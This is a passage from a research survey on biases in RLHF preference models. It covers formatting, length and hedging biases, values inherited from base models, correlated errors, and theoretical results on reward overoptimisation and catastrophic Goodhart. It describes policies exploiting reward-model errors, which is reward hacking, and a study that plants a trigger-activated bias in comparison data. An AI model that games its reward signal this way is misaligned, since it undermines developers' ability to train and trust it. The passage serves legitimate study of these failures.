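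Its training data had the same biases, but they were much weaker. Bold text appeared in 2.40% of preferred answers and 1.74% of rejected ones, and emojis appeared in 0.49% and 0.61%, respectively. The win rates show the direction of a bias but not its size, because scores almost never tie. A consistent bonus of 0.01 points for bold text would produce a win rate near 100% but hardly affect a policy at ordinary values of $\beta$.

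Formatting can decide a close comparison. In one example, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 ranked the more rigorous one first, then reversed its ranking when the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold.

To measure how much biased data it takes to make a preference model favor bold text or lists, researchers removed every pair containing either from a set of up to 71,600. They then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the model's win rate for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. For lists, 0.14% was enough to raise it from 51% to 71.5%. The bias was easy to learn in this experiment because the added pairs were the only evidence about formatting, and the formatted answer won in all of them. Ordinary data would include some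 formatted answers that lost.

The researchers then used a preference model biased towards both bold text and lists to choose among answers from Llama-3-8B. As the number of answers to choose from rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest for such strong selection, so other features must have mattered more to the ranking. A preference model without the added pairs also made both kinds of formatting more common, though generally by less.

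Iterative training had a much larger effect. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons, and the preference model supplied these by picking the best and worst of five answers from the policy. The starting policy used bold text in 0.4% of answers. One round of training on about 60,000 prompts raised this to 4.2%, while three rounds of 20,000 prompts each raised it to 26.9%. PPO reached 22.7%. The first round has few bold answers to promote, but each later round samples from a policy that already writes more of them.

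The researchers did not repeat the iterative runs with the unbiased preference model, so they cannot rule out that some of this increase would have happened without the added bias. Over the three rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on a general benchmark also improved, from 10.2% to 33.1%.

### Comparing preference models with people

A preference model's preference for lists is an error only if it differs from what people want, so a test needs human judgements of the same answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected these judgements for five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, they had GPT-4o write 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four preference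 models.

The preference models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people favoured it in 33.7%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The difference seems to come more from a missing penalty than from a strong attraction. A model that ignored jargon would pick each version about half the time, as these models nearly did, while people clearly disliked jargon. The models also favoured vague answers about 61% of the time, although the human judges in that test were the researchers themselves.

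Structure was different in that people chose the more structured version about as often as the preference models, which chose it 89.5% of the time. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the preference models and −0.12 for people. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that disagreement is noise, since the raters often disagreed among themselves.

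Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the preference models' training data. When only one answer had a list, it won 65.5% of the time, so a model fitted on that feature alone would give a list 0.64 points. When only one answer used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. People rejected jargon in the pairs where little else differed, so jargon in the training data probably came with something they did value, such as expertise. But the two sets of pairs also had different raters and questions, which may explain some of the difference.

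The same explanation works less well for length. Length had about the same correlation with human choices in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter answer. The preference models' mild bias toward longer answers must have come from something else, or from pairs outside the sample.

### Measurements on five preference models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. It covers an older preference model from the OpenAssistant project, based on the DeBERTa network, and four newer ones. The newer ones include Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and Skywork-Qwen-8B, which the Rufus-Air developers later used for reinforcement learning.

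To test the effect of length, the researchers used school mathematics problems, where correctness does not depend on wording. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A preference model that scored only correctness would rank the short and long correct solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

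The table gives the share of problems on which each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The last column comes from a separate test of hedging on four sets of questions.

| Preference model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 |
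| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 |

The older model did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when they were of similar length, so its 83.7% for verbose answers comes almost entirely from rewarding length. All four newer models favoured shorter answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B was nearly as likely to favour a short wrong solution as a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports lower scores for longer mathematics answers, though it compares answers to different questions.

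The penalty may matter less in practice than the table suggests. The researchers also drew 64 ordinary answers to each mathematics problem from a small language model and measured the correlation between score and length among answers to the same problem. It was 0.30 for the older model but between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer ones. The newer models' penalty appears when a rewrite nearly triples a solution's length, which a policy would rarely do on its own.

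The hedging test paired a plain wrong answer with a correct one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Accuracy was 22.6 percentage points lower on average than when the correct answer had no hedge. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one 26.5% of the time, well below chance.

The newer models also penalised hedging in wrong answers. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version only 2% to 28% of the time. One plausible cause is that hedged answers in comparison data are more often wrong or unhelpful, so raters reject them and the models learn to penalise the hedging itself. Fein and colleagues did not check this against the training data.

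They also found that the order of options affects the scores. They listed four possible answers in the question, moved the correct one from first to last, and measured how often each preference model scored it highest. The older model did better when the correct option came last, by up to 37 points, and the newer ones usually did better when it came first. The gap varied by subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 24 points on school mathematics and zero on a set of mixed reasoning tasks. A policy trained on such scores could learn to favour whichever option the user mentions first.

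The last test looked for a preference for a particular language model's style. For each of ten language models $m$, the researchers measured how probable an answer $y$ is under $m$, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(x,y) - \underset{p \neq m}{\mathrm{median}}\; s_p(x,y), \qquad s_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

A high value means that the text is more typical of model $m$ than of the other models. They correlated this value with the scores that five preference models gave to 4,800 answers written by 24 language models. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five preference models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. At 0.37, style would account for about 14% of the variation in how the answers rank.

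This is weaker evidence of bias than the other tests give, because it doesn't control for answer quality, and answers that resemble Qwen's may be better. The correlation also pools answers to different prompts, and scores are not strictly comparable across prompts. Fein and colleagues suggest that the cause is familiar styles in public preference datasets, an explanation that is plausible but untested.

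### Whether length and format are fair evidence of quality

A longer answer may contain more information, and a list may be easier to read. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length can be legitimate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more broadly that features such as length, agreement and confidence each carry some information about quality and are correlated with one another. A correlation between score and length is therefore weak evidence of error, and a good test has to change the feature while keeping the content the same.

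Removing the bold markers from a text changes almost nothing but its formatting. But formatting may itself help the reader, so Zhang and colleagues are too strict in expecting an unbiased model to prefer the formatted version only 50% of the time. The human judgements collected by Bharadwaj and colleagues are a better standard, and the models' preference for structured answers roughly matched them.

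Length is harder to isolate, because someone has to write the extra words. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct its spelling or smooth its style. *RATE* (2024) illustrates the problem with a deliberately irrelevant feature, whether a text starts with a vowel. One text that started with a vowel also contained typing errors, and it scored −7.6. A rewrite that changed the opening and also fixed the errors scored −5.6. When the researchers had the rewrite rewritten to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the opening had not caused the 2-point gain.

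The remedy is to compare the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, since both have been through the same process. When *RATE* did this, much of the apparent length bias in the preference models it examined disappeared. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same method and still found a gap between models and people, but largely because people disliked the padded answers. The two results are compatible, because a preference model's scores can be almost unaffected by length and still be wrong for padded answers.

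Fein and colleagues' mathematics test doesn't require deciding how much length should matter, because a reader should prefer a long correct solution to a short wrong one, however much they value brevity. But this approach works only for questions with checkable answers, and preference models matter most for other questions.

*DynaCF* (2026) tests whether a surface feature decides real comparisons. It rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, verbosity or tone, then checks how much that answer's lead over the rejected one shrinks and whether their order flips.

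Wording can have little effect on how preference models rank ordinary pairs of answers. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword a sample of Anthropic's comparison data without changing the meaning. An OpenAssistant preference model then agreed with the raters on 71% of pairs, down from 74%. Only changes in how positive the text sounded had a clear effect, raising the odds of a new mistake by about 13%. Pairs designed to set style against substance are much harder. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many preference models do little better than chance on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style.

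A reward model may correctly estimate how well length predicts quality in its comparison data, but that estimate can fail once a policy trains on it. Longer answers in the data tend to contain more information because the writers had no reason to pad. A policy gets the same bonus for padding, so training can break this link. Explicit grading criteria have a similar weakness. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of rubrics in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and longer answers met more of these criteria.

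Standard benchmarks may miss these faults because they also reward shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that separate winning from losing answers. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, length and formatting were among the strongest signs of a losing answer, so a preference model could score well there by penalising long, heavily formatted text.

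## Biases inherited from the base model

Two preference models trained on the same comparisons can disagree because they started as different networks. If none of the comparisons indicates whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love", the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't depend on the gap between their scores. The gap after training then depends largely on how the network already represented the two words. Comparison datasets are much smaller than the text that shaped those representations, so they leave many such gaps undetermined.

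Some of what a preference model inherits from its base model is useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares preference models trained on the same data from several base models. One built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on the benchmark's mathematics questions, while one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7%. Even a Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters reached only 69.9%. The Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and the skill evidently carried over. Values can carry over too, but they are harder to detect because they can't be checked against an answer key.

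### Scoring every token

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found a simple way to look for inherited values. They had a preference model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and then examined the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2, including word fragments, code and emoji.

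Researchers ranked words by the scores they received from ten public preference models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data. "LOVE" ranked first in the Gemma-based model and "freedom" in the Llama-based one. The lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama-based one. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers think these low scores come from the comparison data, where such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers, so the base model is not always the cause of a strange ranking.

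Across all ten models, the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how closely their rankings agreed. It added little once the researchers controlled for each model's RewardBench leaderboard position. But the two factors are hard to separate in this sample, because the top three models were all Gemma-based and the next six were all Llama-based.

Most of the models also gave higher scores to more common words. Part of the reason is that positive words are more common in English. But for "the worst thing ever", the effect remained in eight of the ten models after the researchers controlled for sentiment. They suspect it comes from the base model, whose training rewards giving common words a high probability, but they did not test this.

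### Agency and communion

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), measured the difference between "freedom" and "love" using word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers gave the same ten models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and recorded the median rank of each kind of word.

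When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When asked about the worst thing, both differences reversed. This reversal rules out the explanation that one family gives certain words higher scores whatever the question. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When two bell-shaped distributions are that far apart, a random value from the higher one exceeds a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time.

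These preferences are relative, since even the Llama-based models had, on average, more communion words (like "love") than agency words (like "freedom") among their ten top-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models favoured words of authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words of care, loyalty and sanctity. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way for both questions, so they may have more to do with the words than with values.

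The same split between agency and communion appears in the networks that the preference models came from. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns, each a single token in both vocabularies, as answers when asked for the best or worst thing. For the best thing, Llama ranked the agency words higher than Gemma did and the communion words lower. Both differences reversed for the worst thing. This pattern appeared in the base models and in the instruction-tuned versions, from which developers usually build preference models.

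The researchers also asked what preference model would turn Gemma into Llama. The formula for the ideal policy can answer this if it is solved for the score. For a starting policy $\pi_1$ and an optimised policy $\pi_2$,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the usual arbitrary constant. The raw ratio is misleading for rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets a log ratio of 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. On this measure, "Freedom" came first of more than 85,000 shared tokens and "Love" came second to last, ahead only of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and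 the gap tended to grow with size.

Base models and preference models show matching patterns, which suggests that the biases are inherited but does not explain how. An ordinary preference model no longer has the layer that computes token probabilities, so any inherited bias must be in the network's internal representations. Christian and colleagues do not settle how it then affects the scores.

### Same data, different starting networks

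The ten public models differ in more than their base. For example, three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. So Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of preference models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, using identical data and settings within each pair. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons compiled by the developer Skywork, and other pairs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and scored the whole vocabulary again.

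On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first saved copy, narrowed over the first four, and then stayed roughly constant for the rest of training. The models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The comparisons evidently contained some information about these values, but not enough to close the gap.

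More comparisons helped, and their source made little difference. Closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, which is more than Stiennon and colleagues had but fewer than Bai and colleagues had. The figure is only a rough guide, since it comes from one pair of small networks and two kinds of value. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This may preserve more of the starting network than full training would.

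A third starting network, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, did not fit the pattern. Preference models built on it favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. This preference did not fade during training on the Skywork data and may have grown, and the models still differed from the other two families after 106,000 comparisons. If the preference did grow, it is hard to explain as an inherited bias that more data would remove. The same comparisons may affect different networks differently.

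Another pair, built on Gemma and Llama by other developers, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, but the training method may have helped preserve the difference. Those developers kept the layer that predicts text and added a loss term to preserve the network's ability to write, which could also preserve its values. This appears to be the same pair that put "LOVE" and "freedom" first in the 2025 study, so that contrast may be sharper than ordinary training would produce.

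Ordinary comparisons may also contain little information about values. *Value Drifts* (2025), which studied policies rather than preference models, found that preference training on widely used datasets hardly changed the stances a model had learned from instruction tuning. In those datasets, the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. Training on synthetic comparisons whose answers differed widely in values did shift the model's stances.

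The base model also affects more familiar biases, such as favoring a user's wrong answer. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork preference models that share a training pipeline but have different base models, using questions that each model could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the model built on Qwen3-8B preferred it 24% of the time, the one built on Llama-3.1-8B 31%, and the one built on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B 43%. Which of the two larger models did better depended on the questions. The Llama-based model preferred the user's wrong answer more often than the Qwen-based one on school mathematics (51% against 25%), but less often on a set of general-knowledge questions (12% against 20%).

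### Whether inherited values reach the policy

Christian and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these preference models. They write that the bias shows up in the finished language model's behaviour, but their evidence is which words the preference models score highest. Most of this evidence comes from one-word answers, which are very unlike typical comparison data. The comparisons constrain the preference models least on such unusual answers, so the method probably finds inheritance where it is strongest. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, which is somewhat reassuring.

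*PoEM* (2026) comes closer to measuring an effect on the policy. It trained one policy on a Skywork preference model built on Llama-3.1-8B, and five others, each on a smaller Skywork preference model that had learned from the same comparisons. It then searched for the weighted combination of the five policies that best reproduced the first. Most of the weight went to the policy whose preference model was built on Llama-3.2-3B, and the rest to the one whose preference model was built on Qwen3-4B. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combination was closer to the first policy than a second policy trained on the 8B preference model was. Because the Llama-based policy received more weight even though the Qwen model is slightly larger, the result suggests that the preference model's family affects the policy. But these two preference models were also the largest of the five, and the experiment did not examine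 values.

A trained policy may pick up only part of its preference model's bias. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted a bias in the comparison data so that the preference model favoured a distinctive kind of answer whenever a document contained a trigger. On two datasets, the bias measured 0.48 and 0.53 in the preference model but only about 0.08 and 0.12 in the trained policy, or 17% to 23% as much. In theory, this fraction depends on $\beta$ and on how long training runs, and a bias inherited from the base model may not behave like a planted one.

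A policy's base model can also affect how it behaves after preference training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, asked models what a person would say about someone else's cake or poem, given how many stars out of five that person privately thought it deserved. From the answers they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They trained policies from Qwen and Llama on two datasets, with PPO and with DPO. The Qwen policies stayed more informative than the Llama policies throughout, and the choice of dataset shifted both families without closing the gap between them. PPO did bring one measure, the balance between being informative and being kind that the speaker wants to project, to about the same value in every case. All the PPO runs used the same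 preference model, ArmoRM, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened with a preference model built on a different base.

A cleaner test would take a policy and a preference model from each of two model families and train each policy against each preference model, using the same comparison data throughout. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses this kind of crossed design for instruction tuning. It tunes two pretrained models on each other's instruction data and checks whether 32 cognitive biases depend on the pretrained model or the instruction data.

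### When policy and preference model share a base

Developers often build the preference model from the starting policy, so both can make the same errors. If both have learned the same false claim, the policy will often produce it and the preference model may score it highly. Optimisation then makes the error more common. A preference model with different errors would be more likely to give the claim a low score.

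There is good evidence that related language models make the same mistakes, at least when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random guessing. Sharing an architecture added about 8 percentage points to the rate, and coming from the same company added about 7. When one model judged the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially related models, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. The study did not train a scalar preference model, but one built on the same networks could plausibly fail in the same way.

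The KL penalty does not help with a shared bias because it keeps the policy near a starting point that already contains the bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that replacing the KL divergence with related measures of distance would not remove the starting policy's influence.

Suppose two answers to a question about values are equally good, and the starting policy gives the one about freedom 70% of the time. The table shows how often the ideal policy gives that answer for different errors in the preference model.

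| Preference model's error | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates freedom by 0.3 | 76% | 89% | 98% |
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Underrates freedom by 0.3 | 63% | 41% | 10% |

If the preference model shares the base model's bias, weakening the penalty moves the policy from near 70% towards 100%, so no choice of $\beta$ produces an even split. A perfect preference model leaves the 70% unchanged because it scores both answers equally. One with the opposite bias produces an even split at one particular $\beta$, but at lower values the policy favours the other answer.

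Preference models may also favour text from language models in their own family. In *RewardBench 2*, preference models with different bases ranked the same eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Preference models from each family ranked that family's answers slightly higher than preference models from other families did, and this held when the researchers separated the preference models by training data. Differences in answer quality cannot explain this result, because all the preference models ranked the same answers.

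Fein and colleagues measured style by how probable a text is under each language model, and found almost no tendency for preference models to favor the style of their own base model. The correlation between score and Llama-3.1-8B style was 0.19 for Skywork's Llama-based preference model and 0.17 for its Qwen-based one of the same size. For Qwen3-8B style, the correlation was slightly higher for the Llama-based model, at 0.08 against 0.06. Both preference models were trained on the same data, which seems to have affected which styles they scored highly more than their base models did.

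Building the preference model on a different model family from the policy would make their errors less alike, but *RewardBench 2* found that PPO worked less well when the two started from different base models. Combining several preference models does not avoid inherited biases if they all share a base. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when their architectures and developers differ, so changing families may reduce shared errors less than it used to.

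## How optimisation enlarges the preference model's errors

A preference model can score almost every answer correctly and still ruin the policy that developers train on it. Suppose a prompt has many possible answers, all with a true reward of 0, and the preference model gets all but one of them right. It overrates the remaining answer by 5 points, and the starting policy gives that answer a probability of 0.001. The average error over the starting policy's answers is then only 0.005 points. But the ideal policy weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the overrated answer's share becomes

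$$\frac{0.001\,e^{5/\beta}}{0.999 + 0.001\,e^{5/\beta}},$$

which is 13% at $\beta = 1$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.5$.

In this version the overrated answer is no worse than the others, so the training is wasted but does no harm. Suppose instead that the answer is harmful, with a true reward of −5, but still scores 5. The average error is now 0.01 points, and the shares stay the same. The average true reward falls from about zero to −0.65 at $\beta = 1$ and −4.8 at $\beta = 0.5$.

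Ordinary tests would probably miss this fault. If both answers in each test comparison come from the starting policy, only about 2 pairs in 1,000 include the overrated answer, so the fault can lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Reinforcement learning draws far more answers than a test. Bai and colleagues used about 506,000 prompts, so a style of answer that appears once in 1,000 answers would appear about 500 times even if training never made it more common. Best-of-$n$ returns the overrated answer whenever it is among the $n$ draws, which happens 1.6% of the time for $n = 16$ and 63% for $n = 1{,}000$.

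Underrating an answer does much less harm than overrating it. If the preference model underrates a rare answer by 5 points, the policy stops giving that answer and loses at most the answer's small contribution and the chance to make it more common. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. When the researchers introduced errors among those answers, the policy's win rate looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed at a larger one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a preference model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this error, and the training run collapsed.

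The true reward usually rises before it falls, because the preference model ranks most outputs correctly and is wrong only about the ones it scores highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
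| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The starting policy's average true reward is 0.31. Best-of-n raises it to 0.68 at $n = 8$, mostly by replacing A and B with C. At $n = 64$ it falls to 0.35, because D and E turn up often enough to beat C, and with thousands of draws it approaches 0.10, E's true reward. The ideal policy's average true reward similarly peaks at about 0.67 and falls to 0.40 by $\beta = 0.05$, while the average score rises throughout in both cases.

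### When a low average error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They measure error, $\varepsilon$, as the average gap between the preference model's score and the true reward over the answers in the training data, as a fraction of the range of true rewards. They measure the outcome by regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe, for a given $\varepsilon$ and regret limit $L$, if every preference model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

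If every possible answer has some probability of appearing in the data, then for any limit $L$ there is an $\varepsilon$ small enough to make the distribution safe. A similar theorem covers training with a penalty for leaving the starting policy. It guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already the best choice under the true reward and the penalty together.

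The trouble is how small $\varepsilon$ has to be. For a single prompt and no penalty, the condition in the paper reduces to

$$\varepsilon < \frac{L \cdot p_{\min}}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest answer in the data, and no looser condition could gain more than a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. If the rarest answer has a probability of 0.001 and the developer wants regret below 0.1, the average error must be below 0.00007 of the reward range. Language models give most possible answers probabilities far below one in a billion, so no real preference model could meet the condition.

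Developers can't choose $\varepsilon$ freely, because they train until the error stops falling and have to accept the error that remains. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the answers it gives have a combined probability below $\varepsilon$ under that distribution. A preference model could then give these answers the highest scores and still have an average error within $\varepsilon$, provided it was right about everything else.

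Harmful answers can meet this condition because they come in so many forms. Lukas Fluri, summarising the paper on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Raters will hardly ever see such an answer, so the preference model can score it highly while barely increasing its training error. If there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies with no answers in common, then no data distribution is safe. The probabilities of their answers cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one of the policies must fall within the limit. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a hundred such policies would be enough.

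Even with a KL penalty, a preference model can predict choices almost correctly on average while the policy that maximises its scores, minus the penalty, has regret of at least $L$. This theorem for RLHF assumes that the comparison data come from the starting policy, that the starting policy gives every answer some probability, and that every prompt has at least one answer with a low true reward that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

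As an answer's starting probability $p$ falls, its weight in the average error shrinks much faster than the penalty for favouring it grows. Moving nearly all the probability to that answer incurs a penalty of about $\beta \ln(1/p)$ points. For a one-in-a-million answer at $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 1.4 points, and a score lead of 1.6 points is enough for the ideal policy to give the answer 90% of the time. Yet an error of 1.6 points on such an answer adds only 0.0000016 points to the average error.

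These worst-case results prove that a harmful preference model with a low average error exists, but they don't establish how likely training is to produce one. In a summary, Fluri acknowledges that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses. The theorems also assume that the policy is fully optimised, which is rare in practice.

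### Heavy and light tails

Fluri and colleagues ask how large the average error is. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask how often very large errors occur. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error, and look at the chance that a quantity exceeds some high value $u$. The distribution has a heavy tail if this chance falls more slowly than any exponential, that is, if

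$$\lim_{u \to \infty} e^{tu}\,P(U > u) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Otherwise the tail is light. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy ones.

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get a very high average score while staying almost identical to the starting policy. Suppose we change only how often the starting policy gives answers scoring above $u$, raising their total probability to $10/u$. These answers then contribute at least 10 points to the average score. The table gives the new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, in nats, for a heavy tail with $P(U > u) = u^{-3}$ and a light one with $P(U > u) = e^{-u}$.

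| Scores above | New share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

As the policy relies on rarer and more extreme answers, the KL divergence from the starting policy needed to gain the extra 10 points stays near 10 nats with the light tail but falls towards zero with a heavy one. Kwa and colleagues prove that it falls towards zero for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. If the true reward itself has a light tail, a policy so close to the starting policy cannot have gained much true reward, so practically all of the extra score is error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

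The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. The formula for the ideal policy can't be used here, because with a heavy tail the sum $Z(x)$ is infinite at every $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, and that the effect on true reward would depend on the details of training. They also show that the problem can arise without a KL penalty. If developers keep only answers that score above a cutoff, and the errors are independent of true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then raising the cutoff eventually brings the average true reward of the remaining answers back to its level with no cutoff.

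A different penalty could close this loophole. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the score gain finite in cases where limiting the KL divergence does not. The Rényi divergence gives more weight than the KL divergence does to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the order-2 Rényi divergence rises from 9.2 to 18.4 as the KL divergence falls towards zero. The Rényi penalty worked better than the KL penalty in the paper's experiments, but these used artificial heavy tails and deliberate attacks on the preference model.

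Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of the true reward. The ideal policy weights each answer by

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} \cdot e^{X/\beta}.$$

If $X$ is independent of $V$ and the second factor has a finite average, that average is the same at every level of true reward, so it cancels when the weights are rescaled. The policy then has the same distribution of true reward as it would with perfect scores at the same $\beta$, and stronger optimisation always helps.

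The errors still waste some of the optimisation. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are both normal, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\tau$. For a KL divergence of $K$ nats, the gain in true reward is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}\,\sqrt{2K}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, no error and 8 nats, the gain is 4 points. If the errors vary as much as the true reward does, the gain falls to 2.8 points.

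To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two public preference models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also ran a search algorithm to find token sequences that maximised Starling's score. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats.

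So the search found no easy way for a policy to reach extreme scores on these two models, but it covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The test also measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors, though it would be odd for the errors to have a heavy tail if the scores have a light one.

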